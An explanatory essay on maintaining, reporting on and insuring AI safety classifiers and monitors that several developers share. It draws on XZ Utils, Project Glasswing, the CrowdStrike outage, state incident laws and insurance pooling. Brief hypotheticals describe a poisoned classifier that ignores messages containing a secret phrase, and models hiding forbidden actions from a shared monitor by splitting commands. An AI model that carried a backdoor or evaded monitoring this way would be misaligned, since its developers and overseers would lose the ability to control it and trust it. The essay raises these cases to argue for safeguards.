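XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools in most versions of Linux, had one maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022, people who were probably an attacker's accomplices complained that Collin was too slow and should share control. Collin replied that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". He gradually gave more responsibility to Jia Tan, a helpful contributor. In February 2024, Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor into servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating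 why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, so companies that waited for the stable versions never installed it.

With a paid second maintainer, Collin might have had less reason to trust a stranger. The same attack would be harder to find in a classifier. An attacker with access to the training data could teach the classifier to ignore any message containing a secret phrase, and reading the weights or running ordinary tests would probably not reveal it. The maintainer should require two people from different organisations to approve changes to the training data.

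Companies now pay their staff to do much open-source work. A 2024 survey by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, 86% of it as employees' and contractors' time. The money is unevenly spread. In a 2024 survey by the company Tidelift, 60% of maintainers were unpaid. Germany funds some projects through its Sovereign Tech Agency. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSL also sells support contracts, whose buyers keep getting fixes for old versions after other users stop getting them. Adopters of a shared classifier could pay for similar support, and the maintainer could still release urgent fixes to everyone.

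### AI-found flaws in 2026

Finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find vulnerabilities in important software. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. The maintainers of 680 open-source projects had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without outside review.

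VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the full breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
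| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

VulnCheck adds that the number of flaws marked as fixed in the ledger had risen by only 15 since early September. That figure probably makes the maintainers look slower than they are. Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws on the same date, 208 more than the 421 that Garrity (2026) gives for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger may lag because Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only when its disclosure window closes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, finds VulnCheck's criticism only partly justified and points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

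Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog is growing quickly. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to a message on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026). The number of unpatched flaws has since roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers have patched an average of about three flaws a day since May. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no more reports arrived.

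Somebody has to read even the reports that don't need a patch. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 Glasswing reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of valid findings is hard to compare with this, because it relies on the security firms' judgement and includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decide not to fix. Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less urgent than Claude does. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

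Checking has been slow for Anthropic too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and announces free scans for maintainers. Maintainers who accept get more reports but must do more of the checking themselves.

Harnesses and monitors are mostly ordinary software, so their maintainers can expect reports like these. A classifier's maintainer faces a similar problem, because an AI model can write thousands of prompts that get past the classifier. If B sends 5,000 prompts that turn out to be rewordings of 50, the maintainer may lose days finding that out. Adopters should group similar prompts before sending them.

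### Incident reports to California and New York

A defect in a shared component could also oblige several adopters to report to a state government, though only in serious cases. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

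The two laws define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way, covering four kinds of incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with a biological weapon. The second is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The other two are stolen or altered weights and a loss of control, when either leads to injury or death.

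B would have to report if somebody used its model's answer in an attack that injured 60 people, but it wouldn't have to report the missed Hindi requests by themselves. Developer C, which uses the same classifier, would have to report only if its own model had contributed to the attack.

A faulty monitor is more likely to lead to several reports. If developers B, C and D use the same monitor, their models might each learn to hide forbidden actions from it by splitting a command in two. Each developer would have to report this, even if nobody was hurt, if its model did it deceptively during real work and in a way that raised the catastrophic risk enough.

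California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. Under both laws, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A maintainer's warning could lead several adopters to search their logs in the same week, so their reporting deadlines might fall close together.

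Officials might then receive three reports that look unrelated. Both laws require the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither requires developers to list the components they borrowed, so adopters should name the component and its version in the description. Officials can share reports with other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators, which could help states notice a common cause.

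Reports to the state can't replace private warnings because they are exempt from public disclosure, so the other adopters may never see them. The maintainer may also have no duty to report. For example, neither law covers a nonprofit that has never trained a large model.

In New York, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report, and up to $3 million for later violations. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* still allows the developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. B could therefore blame A's monitor for an injury, but that wouldn't excuse a late report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that California's law doesn't explicitly include this right.

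### What a support agreement should contain

Adopters can't rely on a licence for any of this maintenance, so they need a separate agreement. It should set response times like those in the defect table, and shorter ones for defects that attackers are already exploiting. In return, adopters should promise to register a security contact, report defects within a day, and install repairs by a deadline or explain why they haven't.

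The agreement should also require a minimum team size. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so keeping someone on duty at all times takes at least five people, allowing for holidays. At $400,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year, or about $333,000 for each of six adopters. In the earlier example, adopting A's classifier saved B $6 million a year in development costs, so B could easily afford its share. If the team falls below five, the maintainer should have to tell the adopters.

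Notice before withdrawal should last longer than it takes to build a replacement. If B would need nine months, 12 months' notice is reasonable. The maintainer should keep repairing serious defects until the notice period ends.

Finally, an independent host should keep an archive of the code, the weights of every supported version, the training and test data, and retraining instructions. Adopters should get access if the maintainer goes bankrupt or stops answering for 30 days. Once a year, engineers from outside the maintainer's team should try to retrain the classifier from the archive, because otherwise nobody will know whether something is missing until they need it.

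A supplier may hesitate to sign a contract that promises updates, because breaking that promise could support a negligence claim. Its fee therefore has to cover some legal risk as well as the engineers' pay.

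## Insuring a component that many developers share

A and B could each pay an insurer to take on part of this legal risk. Insurance works well for house fires because insurers have records of many thousands of fires, a fire in one town doesn't spread to the next, and an inspector can check a building for sprinklers. An insurer that covered ten adopters of A's classifier would have almost no relevant records, and one flaw could lead to ten claims. It could inspect the classifier but would struggle to set a price from the results.

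### Loss records and signs of care

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no published claims history for any of the specialist AI policies. Two of the sellers, Armilla and AIUC, had been in the market for less than two years. The German insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 but doesn't publish its losses on them. A companion study of 3,054 AI incidents suggests that insurers don't choose which risks to cover based on how often they occur. Seven products cover model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study recorded no incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

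Records would also go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), points out that the tasks AI agents can complete alone are doubling in length about every four months. At that rate, they would become eight times longer during a one-year policy.

Serious failures are so rare that even years without one provide little evidence of safety. If ten developers with separate classifiers have no serious failure in five years, the insurer has 50 developer-years of evidence. By the formula that B used for its test cases, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the yearly failure rate is below 5.8%. It would need 299 developer-years without a failure to bring that limit below 1%. If the ten developers share a classifier that fails for all of them at once, the five years count as only five observations, and the limit rises to 45%.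 Sharing a component therefore makes losses larger and leaves the insurer with less evidence about them.

Judging care is also difficult. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security controls reduce risk the most, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires. Those controls may not help much with AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

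A shared classifier has an advantage here because an insurer could pay virologists to write 299 new test cases and use the results for all ten customers, whereas ten separate classifiers would each need their own tests. The insurer would still have to check how each customer uses the classifier.

### Ten developers and one flaw

Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs 100 units. If one unit is $5 million, this is the $500 million failure from the earlier example. The standard deviation in the table measures how much a year's total cost typically differs from the average.

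| Classifiers | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate ones | 10 | 31 | Practically zero |
| One shared, equally reliable | 10 | 99 | 1% |
| One shared, half the failure rate | 5 | 71 | 0.5% |

If developers use separate classifiers that fail independently, two or more of them have a failure in only 0.4% of years. A shared classifier fails for everyone at once, so the loss is either zero or 1,000 units. If the shared classifier fails half as often as each separate one, the expected loss is halved, but the standard deviation is still more than twice as large.

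Real cases fall between these extremes. If *n* developers each have a probability *p* of losing *L*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two developers' failures, the standard deviation of the total is

*L* × √(*n* *p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

The correlation *ρ* is 0 for separate classifiers with unrelated failures and 1 for a shared classifier that fails for every developer whenever it fails for one. Increasing *ρ* from 0 to 0.2 raises the standard deviation from 31 to 53.

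The insurer has to keep enough capital to pay claims in a bad year. With separate classifiers, 100 units are enough in 99.6% of years. With a shared classifier, the insurer needs 1,000 units to survive any failure. If investors want an 8% annual return on this capital, the ten premiums must total at least 18 units for separate classifiers (10 for expected losses and 8 for capital) but 90 for a shared one. Making the shared classifier twice as reliable lowers the total only to 85.

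These figures exaggerate the difference. A large insurer also covers shipping and hurricane damage, which rarely cause losses in the same year as a classifier does, so the same capital can support all of them. Separate classifiers aren't fully independent either, because one way of wording a request may get past several. And a shared flaw needn't cause ten disasters, because somebody has to exploit it at each developer, and an attacker who has got the answer from one chatbot has little reason to attack the other nine.

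### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, CrowdStrike's Falcon, a shared security component, failed for many of its users at once. Falcon runs deep inside Windows and monitors ordinary computers for signs of an attack, using detection rules that CrowdStrike updates over the internet.

Earlier that year, CrowdStrike had added a way to detect attacks that abuse a channel Windows programs use to communicate. The detection rules could refer to 21 inputs, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. At first, the rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the mistake did no harm. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released rules that required a particular value for that input. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

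CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the rules because it expected 21 inputs. SecurityWeek lists a missing test among the causes, and Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike had relied on testing from March. The faulty update was available for 78 minutes, but more than eight million computers crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

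Estimates of the outage's cost vary widely. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of that. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, put insured losses worldwide at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of "some tens of billions" for total losses in the United States. Insurers coped largely because they had covered so little of the loss. Many cyber policies pay only after an outage has lasted several hours, and only up to a limit.

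Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights because of the CrowdStrike outage and sued the company three months later. Delta puts its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let Delta try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She relied partly on Delta's claim that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also allowed a claim for computer trespass but dismissed others, including product liability, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

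If Delta can prove gross negligence, it might recover far more than the liability cap in CrowdStrike's contract allows. Georgia courts generally don't let a company use a contract to escape the consequences of gross negligence. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court either to find Delta's case weak or to limit damages to a few million dollars, 2LT International News reports. A few million dollars would be roughly 1% of Delta's net loss. The case appears not to have gone to trial or settled by early December 2026.

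Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owes United nothing because other companies have already compensated the airline in full. An adopter with both insurance and a claim against its supplier may therefore have to argue over whether the insurer or the supplier pays first.

The outage spread so widely because CrowdStrike sent the update to everybody at once. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers, about 80,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped there. An insurer could require staged releases to limit losses in the same way, although a staged release of A's classifier would reveal extra false alarms much better than extra misses.

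### Exclusions for generative AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. If an AI system injured somebody, the insurer and its customer had to argue about whether an ordinary liability policy covered the injury. Insurers call this "silent" cover and are now getting rid of it.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures a customer or passer-by (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG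 35 08 applies to separate coverage for products and completed work.

By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the insurers that had filed to use the ISO wording or their own version. State-approved insurers offered no replacement for the lost cover (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

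The wording is broad. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) quotes a definition that includes any model that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", such as text or code. The gpt-oss-safeguard models easily fit this definition because they write out their reasoning. A small classifier that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe" might not fit it. But this would rarely help B, because an injury caused by its chatbot's answer arises out of generative AI whichever classifier B used. A might be able to argue that its own product isn't generative, though its insurer would reply that the injury still came from a chatbot.

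### Specialist policies and AIUC-1

B can buy a specialist AI policy instead. Leung and colleagues list liability limits of $25 million from Armilla and $50 million from AIUC. Even the larger policy would pay only a tenth of a $500 million failure. Under Munich Re's product, the developer promises its customers that a model will perform to a certain standard, and Munich Re pays if it doesn't. Munich Re caps its payout under each promise and asks for regular reports, which may let it notice a cluster of failures early.

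Specialist insurers also try to avoid correlated losses. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that start with a failure at an upstream model provider, because three providers account for more than 80% of business use. Such an exclusion could accidentally discourage sharing. If it were worded to include any outside AI component, B would be insured against a mistake by its own classifier but not against the same mistake by A's. B should ask its insurer about this before adopting an outside component. Trout and colleagues consider the exclusion unenforceable without logs detailed enough for the insurer to prove which component failed.

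AIUC ties its insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. To become certified, a company lets auditors examine its policies and technical safeguards and run thousands of simulated attacks on its AI agents every quarter. LRQA, which works with AIUC on certification, names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. ElevenLabs used its certificate to get insurance for its voice agents. AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune that insurance is an alternative to regulation, which is hard to get right, and to voluntary promises, which companies were already abandoning.

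An insurer has some incentive to be strict, because it loses money if it approves careless customers. But AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and sells the insurance, while other insurers provide the money behind its policies. AIUC could profit from lenient certificates for several years before those insurers noticed.

AIUC-1 certifies an agent rather than a component inside it. Ten developers could all pass with the same classifier and share the same blind spot. An insurer that gave each of them a discount for the certificate would underestimate its total risk unless it also asked which classifier they used.

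### What the largest developers can buy

OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to a press report relayed by Insurance Journal (2025), though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models. Leung and colleagues cite his explanation that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's very large loss, but can't easily price an upstream mistake that hits many customers at once.

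OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, EconoFact notes, though it isn't clear how much. Neither company seems to have published the terms of its insurance.

Insurers therefore have little influence over whether the largest developers share classifiers, because a company that pays for most of its own losses doesn't need an insurer's approval. A smaller developer may need that approval, particularly if its customers or lenders require insurance.

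### Four ways to carry a $5 billion loss

If A's classifier failed for all ten developers and each lost $500 million, the total loss would be $5 billion. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion, so there is probably enough private capital to cover the full loss, although someone would still have to organise the cover.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Up to what limit | Effect on care |
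|---|---|---|---|
| Captive insurer | The developer that owns it | What the owner puts in, plus any reinsurance | Strong, though no outsider checks the owner |
| Mutual | All the members | The mutual's funds, plus any reinsurance | Strong if members inspect each other and careless ones pay more |
| Layered pool | Insurers, then the whole industry, then perhaps taxpayers | In nuclear power, about $500 million from insurers and $13 billion from the industry | Good in the lower layers, weaker above them |
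| Government backstop | Insurers at first, then mostly taxpayers | $100 billion a year for terrorism | Weak, unless the government sets conditions or charges for the risk |

A captive is an insurance company owned by the company it insures. OpenAI has discussed creating one. A captive keeps money available for claims and can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Without reinsurance, it doesn't spread the loss to anyone else, so a $500 million payout by B's captive would cost B the full $500 million.

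A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear operators own one called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mainly covers damage to their own plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators also set up an institute that inspects plants and shares information about incidents, and well-run plants pay lower premiums. Trout and colleagues credit this system with improving the industry's safety culture and report a sharp fall in serious incidents. AI developers could copy this system, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that they could lend engineers to an AI mutual, much as the nuclear industry does.

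A mutual made up only of A's adopters, however, would offer little protection if the shared classifier failed for all of them at once. Suppose ten members each pay in $50 million. The mutual can cover a $500 million failure at one member, but if the classifier fails for everyone, each member gets back only the $50 million it paid in. The mutual therefore needs members that use other classifiers, or reinsurance from companies outside the AI industry.

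The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a layered system of compensation for nuclear accidents. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. If that isn't enough, every operator in the country contributes to a second layer of about $13 billion, regardless of which one had the accident. Above this, the operators owe nothing more and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation. The second layer gives each operator a good reason to care about the others' safety.

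This layer has the same weakness as the mutual. If the ten adopters had a similar pool, insurers would pay the first $500 million of the $5 billion and each developer would owe $450 million, only $50 million less than without the pool. If ten developers that use other classifiers joined, each of the 20 would pay $225 million. The newcomers might reasonably object to paying for a classifier they chose not to use, so A's adopters would have to pay a larger share. The nuclear version works better because reactors at different sites rarely melt down at the same time.

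*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adopting more of the nuclear model. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to buy insurance. Nobody else would be liable to the victims. In the running example, victims could sue B but not A. A and B would no longer both need insurance against the same claims, but the arrangement would have the same drawbacks as any other legal shield for suppliers.

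The American terrorism insurance programme is the best-known government backstop. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Some construction projects stopped because their loans required this coverage, and airlines could not fly without it. Congress created the programme in 2002. Under the current rules, the government pays 80% of insured losses above each insurer's deductible, until the yearly total reaches $100 billion. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made the people it protects less careful. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has earned the government a small profit.

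*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes charging developers for government protection according to their risk, which experts would estimate in surveys. A developer could then lower its fee by adding a second classifier. The estimates would be rough, but the fee would still encourage more care than free protection does.

For a $5 billion loss, a mutual with varied members and outside reinsurance seems the best of the four arrangements. It spreads the loss further than a captive, and it gives engineers who understand classifiers a reason to inspect each other's work. Taxpayers should cover only losses too large for any private arrangement, such as those from a pandemic.

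### When an insurer would want variety

An insurer that covers only B should welcome A's classifier if it halves B's chance of failure, because the insurer's expected loss falls from 1 unit to 0.5 and the standard deviation falls from about 10 to 7. For an insurer that covers all ten adopters, the standard deviation instead rises from 31 to 71. If ten insurers each cover one adopter, all of them may offer a discount for using A's classifier. Their reinsurer then holds the concentrated risk and may be the first to object.

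An insurer's terms also depend on the size of the possible loss. For a detector of abusive images, where each miss costs little, an insurer can afford ten claims at once and will mostly care about the average loss. For a component that guards against biological weapons, it is more likely to insist that developers use different components, or to offer only a small policy. It could also cap its total payment for a single flaw. If ten developers each had a $50 million policy and the cap was $200 million, each would receive only $20 million when all ten made full claims. A developer wouldn't know in advance how much cover it had, because this would depend on how many others made claims.

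Each developer can run A's classifier alongside its own, which gives insurers both sharing and variety. Suppose A's fails in 0.5% of years, and when it does, each developer's own classifier has a 20% chance of failing too. If those second failures are independent, the expected total loss is 1 unit a year and the standard deviation is about 17. Both are lower than with ten separate classifiers or a shared one alone. The result depends on the developers' own classifiers being different. If the developers all trained theirs on the same public examples, a request that got past A's classifier could get past all of theirs too.

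An insurer could therefore give its largest discount to developers that use both. It would need each customer to list its safety components and their versions, to count how many customers depend on the same one. It could also require staged updates and prompt repairs, as in a good support agreement. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar count of how many AI agents depend on the same model providers and cloud companies, and say nobody keeps one systematically. Insurers could add classifiers and monitors to that count at little cost, through the forms that customers already fill in when they apply.
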